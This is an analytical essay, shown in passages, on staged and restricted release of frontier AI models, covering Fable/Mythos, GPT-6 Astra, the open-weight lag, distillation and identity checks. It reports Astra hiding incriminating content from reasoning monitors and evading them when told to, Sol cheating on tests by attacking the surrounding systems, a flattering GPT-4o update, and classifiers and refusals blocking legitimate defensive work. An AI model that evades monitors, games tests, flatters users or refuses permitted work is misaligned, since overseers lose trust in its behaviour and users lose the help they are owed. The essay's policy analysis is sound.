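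The model itself was no less capable. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the new version for Glasswing partners, as two configurations of one model. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 had safeguards that passed dangerous requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic now considered them "robust enough for a general release". To release the model quickly, Anthropic had made the safeguards broad enough that they also caught harmless requests. This is defensible because a biologist who gets a weaker answer loses less than the victim of an attack that narrower safeguards would have let through.

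Anthropic has not explained how safeguards that did not exist on 2 June were ready on 9 June. The last tests may have finished that week, or the earlier statement may have been out of date when it appeared. Commercial pressure may also have played a part. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic never said what test result would be good enough. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered a suspension. According to Anthropic's later account, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards.

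The private stage had lasted nine weeks, less than the usual 90 days for repairing a single flaw. A maintainer who received a report on 7 April would have had until 6 July. The public list of individual flaws was even further behind than the totals, with only 27 shown as fixed when VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, checked it nearly three weeks after it opened. If the private stage was meant to give defenders time to prepare, it ended early. The unrepaired flaws mattered less if Fable 5's safeguards kept attackers from using the model to find them, so the decision depended almost entirely on those safeguards.

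Repairs continued after the launch, but a backlog remained. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws, of which 629 (12%) had been repaired. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's records after almost five months and found that its dashboard showed 421 repairs while its detailed list showed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, but the figures come from Anthropic's own list.

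The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to having to take Anthropic's word for its results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likened the launch to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019. Withholding a model does attract attention, but it can still be justified. The UK AI Security Institute provided some outside evidence of the danger when it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The criticism of the secrecy is harder to answer, because Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, but that does not explain why the totals disagree.

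### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra before it restricted access to the model. After the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part, the company paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delayed the release for more testing.

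By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software, Astra scored 39%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also gave the evidence for releasing the model. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. When OpenAI gave the models very hard security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to cheat in about half the tests and Astra in none.

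One result counted against releasing Astra. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of that reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway because it was less likely than Sol to break rules and because other monitoring was in place. The decision may have been right, but the framework gives no formula for weighing a model's better behaviour against the greater difficulty of monitoring it. OpenAI also did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

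The order of access was as follows.

| Date | Who could use Astra |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | OpenAI's staff |
| Before launch | Outside testers and the US government |
| 3 September | Selected organisations, including members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for computer security defenders |
| 4 September | Plus subscribers, in OpenAI's tools for work and programming |
| The following week | API customers, and businesses whose administrators had switched it on |
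| October | Still no free users, who got the smaller GPT-6 Luna |

Some Plus subscribers read that Astra was available to them but couldn't find it. Notebookcheck explained that only users on the more expensive Pro plan saw it in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI compensated paying users with one extra reset of their usage limits for each day they had waited.

Defenders had a more serious reason to complain. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch version would review code and write repairs but refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show whether a flaw is real and that defenders need to avoid wasting time on false alarms. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for Daybreak members in the following weeks. It also warned that its monitoring would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

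OpenAI gave two reasons for starting with selected organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to give businesses time to deal with weaknesses in their software. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson told Fortune the limited start would also let OpenAI add computing capacity, because Astra was "a very large model".

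Capacity better explains the order of access. Plus subscribers got access one day after the first organisations. A day is long enough to notice a gross malfunction or an overloaded server, but too short to secure a company's software or learn much about misuse. OpenAI has also put its best customers first when it had less safety reason to do so. VentureBeat reported that existing paying users had priority when GPT-5 was short of computing power in August 2025, and according to OpenAI, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol went to Pro subscribers first in September 2026. Free users were excluded because of the model's cost.

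Safety concerns explain why OpenAI delayed Astra in August and restricted security work in the public version, but they apparently had little effect on which paying customers got access first. Anthropic had been more open than OpenAI about its reasons when it released Fable 5. It said that subscribers were getting access in stages because capacity was limited, and it sold the model to API customers without limits from the first day.

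### Why the last stages run together

Suppose a model has a serious failure that affects one user in a million each week. The first two group sizes in this table are illustrative, and the others are roughly ChatGPT's user numbers.

| Group | Users | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and testers | 5,000 | One in about four years |
| Early customers | 100,000 | One in ten weeks |
| Paying users | 100 million | 100 a week |
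| All users | 1.2 billion | 1,200 a week |

The developer will almost certainly see no cases in the first group. If it then opens the model to all paying users, it will see about 100 in the first week, before it has had time to study one.

Seeing no failures in an early stage is weak evidence that failures will be rare enough to cause few cases after wide release. If a failure affects each user with probability *p*, the chance that *n* users all escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with seeing no cases. After a week without a failure among 5,000 users, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000. Among 1.2 billion users, that would mean 720,000 cases a week. To show that a failure affects fewer than one user in a million, the developer would need to see no cases among about 3 million users.

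Cheap access makes it easy to skip the stage at which a few million people use a model. GPT-3's waiting list limited user growth for 17 months. Now anyone with $20, including someone who wants to misuse the model, can become a paying user in minutes. Anthropic expanded access to Fable 5 from about 200 organisations to all its customers in one day. A public launch also tends to bring the largest rush of users at the start, when the developer knows least about the model.

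A developer could instead open the model to a random 1% of accounts. For ChatGPT that would be 12 million people a week, and the one-in-a-million failure would affect about 12 of them. This group would resemble later users much more closely than employees or security companies do. That reduces a serious weakness of staged release, which is that a stage can go well because of who the early users are rather than because of the model. However, customers who are left out will complain, and an attacker who opens a few hundred accounts will probably get in. A random sample is therefore useful for finding accidents but does little to keep a dangerous ability from criminals.

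### Updates are releases too

Developers also change models that are already public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that most ChatGPT users were talking to. Several hundred million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The company regarded the change as minor and did not announce it beforehand. The new version flattered people excessively. It also encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced anger and doubts, which can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

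*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made a model too flattering. OpenAI had changed several parts of the training at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automatic tests, and the small random group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it relied on the favourable results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, complaints had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

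OpenAI had tested the update through something like a staged release, first with internal testers and then with a small sample of users. The sample did not reveal the model's flattery because OpenAI measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The case also shows the value of being able to reverse a release, because OpenAI could not have withdrawn the flattering version in a day if it had published the weights.

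Updates to a released model can also be risky. A new version of GPT-4o reached far more people in one day than GPT-2 did in all its stages. Developers can't repeat every test after every small correction, but they can decide how much to test based on how much the behaviour might change and how many people will be exposed. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and promised to treat problems of personality and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to let some volunteers try certain updates first.

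New products can also change a model's risks. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI began giving some subscribers dots, which are agents based on Astra that act for days without supervision. Such agents can fail in ways that a chat can't. OpenAI (2026) added a section on dots to Astra's system card, which reports the model's safety tests. The company thereby accepted that a new way of using an existing model needs its own safety information.

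### What developers have promised

Several companies have published safety frameworks that describe what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. These frameworks are closer to conditions for release than to plans for releasing a model in stages.

| Framework | Main commitment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | At the High level, sufficient safeguards before release; at the Critical level, during development as well |
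| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Before launching a model that has reached a critical capability level, a review of the written case that it is safe; for some models, also before large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for improving safety |

Under OpenAI's framework, Astra's Critical rating led to stricter security during training, and the company held back work that didn't meet it. Anthropic's policy is looser than it used to be. Earlier versions committed the company to stop if it could not implement the required safeguards, while the 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

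None of the three says which groups should get a model first, how long each stage should last, or what result should send the model back a stage. The company that wants to sell the model also judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. It should at least say what kind of evidence it will look for, such as a minimum period without a new universal jailbreak, or a maximum rate of serious incidents among the first million users. Having to state this before launch would make it harder for the company to lower its standards when a competitor released something better. Keeping some figures secret may still be justified, since models and attacks may change too fast for fixed numbers, and a published threshold might show attackers where to aim.

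Developers sometimes delay a release despite commercial pressure, as OpenAI did when it accepted a delay of several weeks for its most important product. But the pressure is strongest once the launch date is public and customers are waiting, when each further day of testing also costs the most. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

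## How long restrictions delay people who have other options

OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases makes sense because a developer can withhold only its own model. Someone who can't get that model may find a substitute, such as a rival's model, downloadable weights, a stolen copy or an account bought from an intermediary. The restriction delays that person only until they find one, while someone without the money, skill or contacts to search has to wait for a public release.

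### The delay as a calculation

Commey uses this idea to compare the effects of a release on sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. Commey assumes that anyone still without a substitute has the same chance of finding one each week. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a member still has none after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*). The rates for different routes add up, so an attacker with a rate of 0.5 through rival models and 0.45 through theft and intermediaries has a total rate of 0.95.

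An immediate release gives everyone the model, but it only makes a difference to people who would otherwise still be waiting. If the model adds an amount *q* to what a user can do, the release adds this much on average by time *t*:

added capability = *q* × exp(−λ*t*)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Opportunists have almost no way to find a substitute, so their rate is close to zero.

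| Time since the decision | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79*q* | 0.84*q* | nearly *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | nearly *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | nearly *q* |

After a year of restriction, about 61% of sophisticated attackers would have the capability anyway, compared with half of defenders. A release would therefore help the average defender more than the average sophisticated attacker, and it would help opportunists most. Whether it would do more good than harm depends on how many people are in each group and what they do with the model.

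The comparison between attackers and defenders is sensitive to its assumptions. It treats the model as equally useful to both, but Commey's baseline sets *q* at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, a release helps attackers more during the first seven months and defenders more after that. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at a rate of 0.2, a release helps attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders after a year.

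### Whether defenders can use a head start

A developer can also give selected defenders the model first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, and release it to the public later. This gives the defenders a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

Suppose that defenders finish this work at a rate of μ per year and that the private period lasts *T* years. The probability density for finishing at exactly time *t* is μ × exp(−μ*t*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is exp(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from 0 to *T* gives

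chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)*T*)]

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before public release. The rates in the table are illustrative. A μ of 2 means defenders need six months on average, and a μ of 0.5 means they need two years.

| Length of private period | μ = 2, λ = 0.95 | Slower defenders: μ = 0.5, λ = 0.95 | Faster attackers: μ = 2, λ = 2 |
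|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 6 months | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 12 months | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

In the first case, extending the private period from three months to twelve raises the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.64. Extending it further adds very little, because one side has usually finished by then. Slow defenders would probably lose even with unlimited time. With the somewhat faster defenders in Commey's baseline (μ = 2.5), the two figures would be 0.42 and 0.70.

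The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would give a chance of 0.27 in the first case. Volunteers had repaired 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them by November, so they are probably closer to the slow case. Mozilla may be faster than either case. Paying people to check and install repairs could therefore do more than keeping a model private for longer.

### What the calculation leaves out

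Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. This is reasonable for theft, but not for the most important substitute, an open-weight model, which attackers and defenders can download on the same day. A restriction delays nearly everybody until that day, and afterwards only those who can't run the download or find someone who hosts it. A constant rate also describes open-weight releases poorly, because they come every few months and keep getting better.

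The formulas treat access as all or nothing, so they count a substitute as either good enough or useless. In practice, a weaker model may be able to find a flaw in a program but not carry out the whole break-in. The formula for the head start also treats protection as one job, although thousands of organisations have to install the fixes.

Commey chose the rates to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. The paper lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute and how much harm opportunists would do with a public release.

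The full model also includes the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for irreversible releases. It compares four policies, and each is best for some input values. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then publish the weights | 31.3% |
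| Keep the model hosted or restricted | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Keeping the model restricted was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide. Its share also rose from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38.2% where it was highest. The speed of sophisticated attackers mattered less: the share fell from 25.3% where they were slowest to 12.9% where they were fastest. Someone defending a restriction therefore has to show that opportunists would do a lot of harm, because showing that it would slow sophisticated attackers isn't enough.

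### How far behind open-weight models are

The best available evidence on waiting times is the lag of open-weight models, which is the time between a closed model's appearance and that of an equally capable open-weight one. Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. It found an average lag in general capability of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range for the lag in computer security in mid-2026.

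| Ability | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Various, tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various, tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Computer security | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Computer security | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
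| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

Developers can train a model on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the longer lag on secret tests is probably more accurate. The estimates also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies haven't released, so the real gap between open-weight models and the best that exist is larger.

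AISI's estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also put GLM-5.2's security skills at the level of Opus 4.6, but found the model still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

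The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from before April 2026, so the comparison is of little help in estimating how soon open-weight models will catch up with the large improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought that month. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested the next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

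K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, and the simulated network had no staff who might notice failed attempts. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need the best model, which is another reason to doubt that access is all or nothing.

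Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Z.ai says on the model's Hugging Face page that its security skills "developed faster than we expected" during the last part of its training. According to Z.ai, the model set a record on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. Epoch AI's broader security index puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both results can be right, because finding a flaw takes less skill than exploiting it.

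GLM-5.3 is already good enough for some attacks. When developers publish a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and attack users who haven't received the update yet. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to do this with fixes for the Firefox browser, producing attacks on six versions that needed only one click by the victim and cost about $1,000 each. Withholding a stronger model can't prevent these attacks, but getting updates to users faster can.

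### What it takes to use a substitute

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. At $32,000 each, the price of an Nvidia H200 in early 2025, 64 chips would cost about $2 million. A criminal group or a government could pay this or rent the chips, but a small hospital probably could not. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the largest open-weight models mainly help attackers with a lot of resources. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes such models itself.

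The cost of chips protects less than this suggests, because people can use the model through a web page or API from Moonshot or another company that hosts the weights. So opportunists also get a substitute once somebody offers one that is cheap and easy to use. Their rate is therefore above zero, and a release could add at most "nearly *q*" for them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are less capable than K3 but much easier to run. The larger one needs a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can provide. Before releasing them, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as harmful as possible, to see what an attacker could achieve. Zhang reports that this version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek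 and Moonshot scored about as well, so most of the capability was already public. OpenAI still concluded that the release might add some biological capability.

Hosted closed models usually have better protection against misuse than open-weight ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, found that the larger gpt-oss model refused 47.1% of them, the most of any open-weight model tested. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 5.6%. No open-weight model came close to the refusal rates of the best closed models. So an opportunist who switches from a closed model to an open-weight one gets a less capable model, but one that is less likely to refuse.

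Legitimate businesses have found these models good enough too. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to adapt. This demand gives hosting companies a reason to keep offering them, though it doesn't show that they match frontier models in an attack.

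### Copying a model through its answers

A company can shorten the wait for a substitute by training its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but a rival can also distill a developer's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's outputs, which they collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. When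 Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, a number that a busy programmer could also reach. Limiting each customer's requests therefore wouldn't have stopped the copying. Anthropic instead looked for thousands of similar requests across accounts that shared payment methods or timing.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling chips to China, and outsiders can't check how it identified them. It also argues that copying explains much of the rapid progress of Chinese models, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much copying improved them. If the argument is right, putting a model on a public page makes substitutes for it appear sooner. This is a reason to limit the most dangerous models to a small group, since rivals can't collect answers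 from a model they can't reach. Commey's calculation leaves out this effect because it uses the same rate of finding substitutes whether the closed model has millions of customers or a few hundred.

The American government is trying to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese developers could use such chips abroad without importing them. American AI companies are also acting against copying, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combination as a serious threat to Chinese developers. Moonshot usually has a major release every six months. It expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according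 to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

If attackers depended on such releases, and the average wait for a substitute rose from six months to a year, defenders with a μ of 2 and a private period of twelve months would have a 0.63 chance of finishing first, up from 0.49. The real effect could be smaller because other developers may have enough chips, and copying could make up for part of the shortage, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reports. The rule also does not affect models whose weights are already public.

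### Why open weights are different

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. Waiting has some value even when a release looks safe, because the developer may learn something in the meantime that changes its mind.

The danger of a published model can also grow after its release. Cheaper chips let more people run it, and a method for removing its safeguards works on every copy. One person can retrain the model to obey any request and share the result, so that others don't need to know how. Tse and colleagues point out that even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken the safeguards. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can make users install it. A licence that prohibits misuse is also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos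 and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although their licence prohibited it.

Özcan and colleagues propose opening models in steps as developers demonstrate that each step is safe. Z.ai took a small step in this direction with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and it worked with vetted security partners during that time. Two weeks is long enough to find some serious faults in the model but too short to prepare the world for it. With a μ of 2 and a λ of 0.95, the formula gives defenders a 7% chance of finishing in time.

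### Whether a few months are worth having

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren argued that restricting access to Mythos no longer mattered because open-weight models had closed the gap. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such capabilities away from attackers. Kimi K3's results a month later show that he was too early, at least for the most difficult attacks. Aspen Digital reports that the security company XBOW was more careful, judging that GLM-5.2 would have been another Mythos only if it had come out six months sooner.

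A stronger argument against restrictions is that they can hurt defenders more than attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the records private. Commey points out that nobody compared the models under the same conditions, so the case doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how long they delay the work. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested open-weight model ready for emergencies.

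Commey also warns that a company may restrict a model more than is good for the public, because it earns money from controlling access whether or not this makes anyone safer. Companies that publish weights have their own interests too, such as attracting developers and weakening competitors that sell access, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

AISI, by contrast, argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. The advantage doesn't disappear when an open-weight model catches up, because by then the closed models have usually improved again. If the length of the security tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, an attacker whose model is six months behind the best one can complete tasks about 40% as long. But this helps only defenders who have access to the best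 model. A hospital limited to the same older model as the attacker gains nothing directly, though it benefits if its software suppliers have used the better one.

The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. He is probably right about hospitals, but if they are that slow, a few months of delay won't be enough for them either unless somebody helps them use the time.

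A restriction does nothing against a government that already has a similar model, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. It is then worth having only if it prevents enough harm by opportunists or avoids a large enough irreversible risk. That is hard to show in computer security once open-weight models can do the same task, because defenders have so much use for the capability. The case for restriction is stronger in biology, because few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses to protect others, a single successful attack could be catastrophic, and a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

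## Accounts, identity checks and restricted versions

A developer that wants to give a dangerous ability to some people and withhold it from others has to tell them apart, and often can't do so from the request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this request to repair the flaws, or a thief might send it with stolen code to exploit them. Providers of hosted models therefore also look at who is asking, where they are and what else they have asked for.

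The table lists the main controls in roughly the order in which a request meets them.

| Control | What the provider needs to know | What it stops | Whom it wrongly excludes | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | An email address or phone number, often a card | Anonymous use and casual mischief | People without a card | Links requests to a person |
| Country | Network and billing address | Use where the provider doesn't operate | Honest residents of those countries | Reveals location |
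| Age | A birth date, patterns of use, or an ID | Children's use of products for adults | Adults who seem young or have no ID | Small for a birth date, large for a face scan |
| Usage limits | The number of requests per account | Misuse or copying on a large scale | Heavy users who can't pay for more | Very small |
| Identity or organisation check | A photo ID and selfie, or company records | People who won't give their real name | People without accepted documents | Sensitive documents that can leak |
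| Safeguards on the request | The text of the request and the answer | Dangerous help | People whose honest work resembles an attack | Software examines private conversations |
| Retained records | Past conversations | Misuse spread over many requests | Organisations that can't let outsiders keep their data | Staff, courts or thieves may read them |
| Suspension | The account's history | Further misuse from that account | People banned by mistake | The provider keeps a record of the case |

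### From the login page to the identity check

Suppose the only computer specialist at a small hospital reads about a new flaw in its database software. She wants Claude to write a short program that checks whether the hospital's copy is vulnerable.

She first needs an account. Opening one takes a few minutes, so the requirement stops hardly any determined people, but it lets the provider count her requests, warn her and block her. She will also need to pay, because Anthropic relaxes its security safeguards only through a programme that isn't open to free accounts. Paying by card adds a name and the bank's own checks.

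A provider can estimate a user's country from their network address and payment card. People can disguise their location or buy accounts from resellers, so a country check mainly stops those who don't try to get around it, including every honest user in an unsupported country. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons the company may ban someone after an identity check, so an honest user can prove who they are and still lose the account.

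Usage limits require no personal information beyond a count of each user's requests. They slow down anyone who wants to send thousands of requests, such as a rival collecting answers or an attacker trying one wording after another. They also slow down security reviews of large programs, which take many requests. On Anthropic's $20 Pro plan, approved users pay extra for any use of Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. On the more expensive Max plan, Mythos and the public version, Fable, can together use up to half of the weekly limit.

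The identity check requires the user to photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and she may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says this usually takes less than five minutes. It does not accept photocopies, temporary paper documents or digital IDs. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and many people with proof hold documents that a foreign company's software may not recognise.

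An identity check confirms who someone is but doesn't reveal what they intend, so a professional criminal with a clean record and a real job at a software company would pass. The check can still deter people who fear the police, and it makes it harder for banned users to return.

### One model in two versions

If the hospital's specialist sends her request to Fable, she may not get Fable's answer. Fable and Mythos share one trained model and differ only in the software around it. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text by subject, determine whether an exchange touches on a restricted subject. If it does, the system checks the account's permissions. For an ordinary account, it blocks Fable's answer and can pass the request to a weaker model. For an approved account, it lets Mythos continue unless the request falls under a restriction that still applies.

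Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers for three kinds of request, according to Cabili: computer security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to extract the model's abilities for use in a rival system. Requests that triggered a classifier went to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this affected less than 5% of sessions on average.

Selling one model in two versions is much cheaper than training two models. The developer can also adjust the classifiers without retraining the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, though virology and toxicology remained off limits.

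Under this design, the public version still has all the capabilities of the restricted one. Safeguards sometimes fail, and anyone who gets past the classifiers has the full model. A developer could avoid this problem by removing the dangerous ability through training, but it would then have nothing special to offer defenders, and the model might become worse at related harmless work.

According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, its restricted version of GPT-5.5, mainly to be more permissive about security work and didn't expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary model. This approach changes the model's own willingness to help as well as the filters around it.

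Anthropic has since loosened the public version and opened the restricted one to more people.

| Version | Safeguards on Fable | Who could use Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (June 2026) | Restricted requests went to Opus 4.8 | Partners in Project Glasswing |
| 5.1 (by September 2026) | Fewer interventions; restricted biology requests could go to Opus 5 | Vetted partners, then from October any approved member of a wider programme |
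| 5.2 (November 2026) | Strong safeguards in computer security and biology | Approved security professionals and life scientists |

Axios reported that Fable 5.1 had 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, a figure that probably includes the August change, and roughly 60% fewer on computer security for some users. Developers had complained about the interventions, and the founder of one company that routes requests between models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. A provider therefore has a stronger commercial reason to correct excessive caution than excessive leniency, because the victims of an attack are usually not its customers.

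Anthropic kept the two versions in the release announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even after the changes, the public versions have limited use for security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said in October that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", although programmers could still use the models to review their code and repair known flaws.

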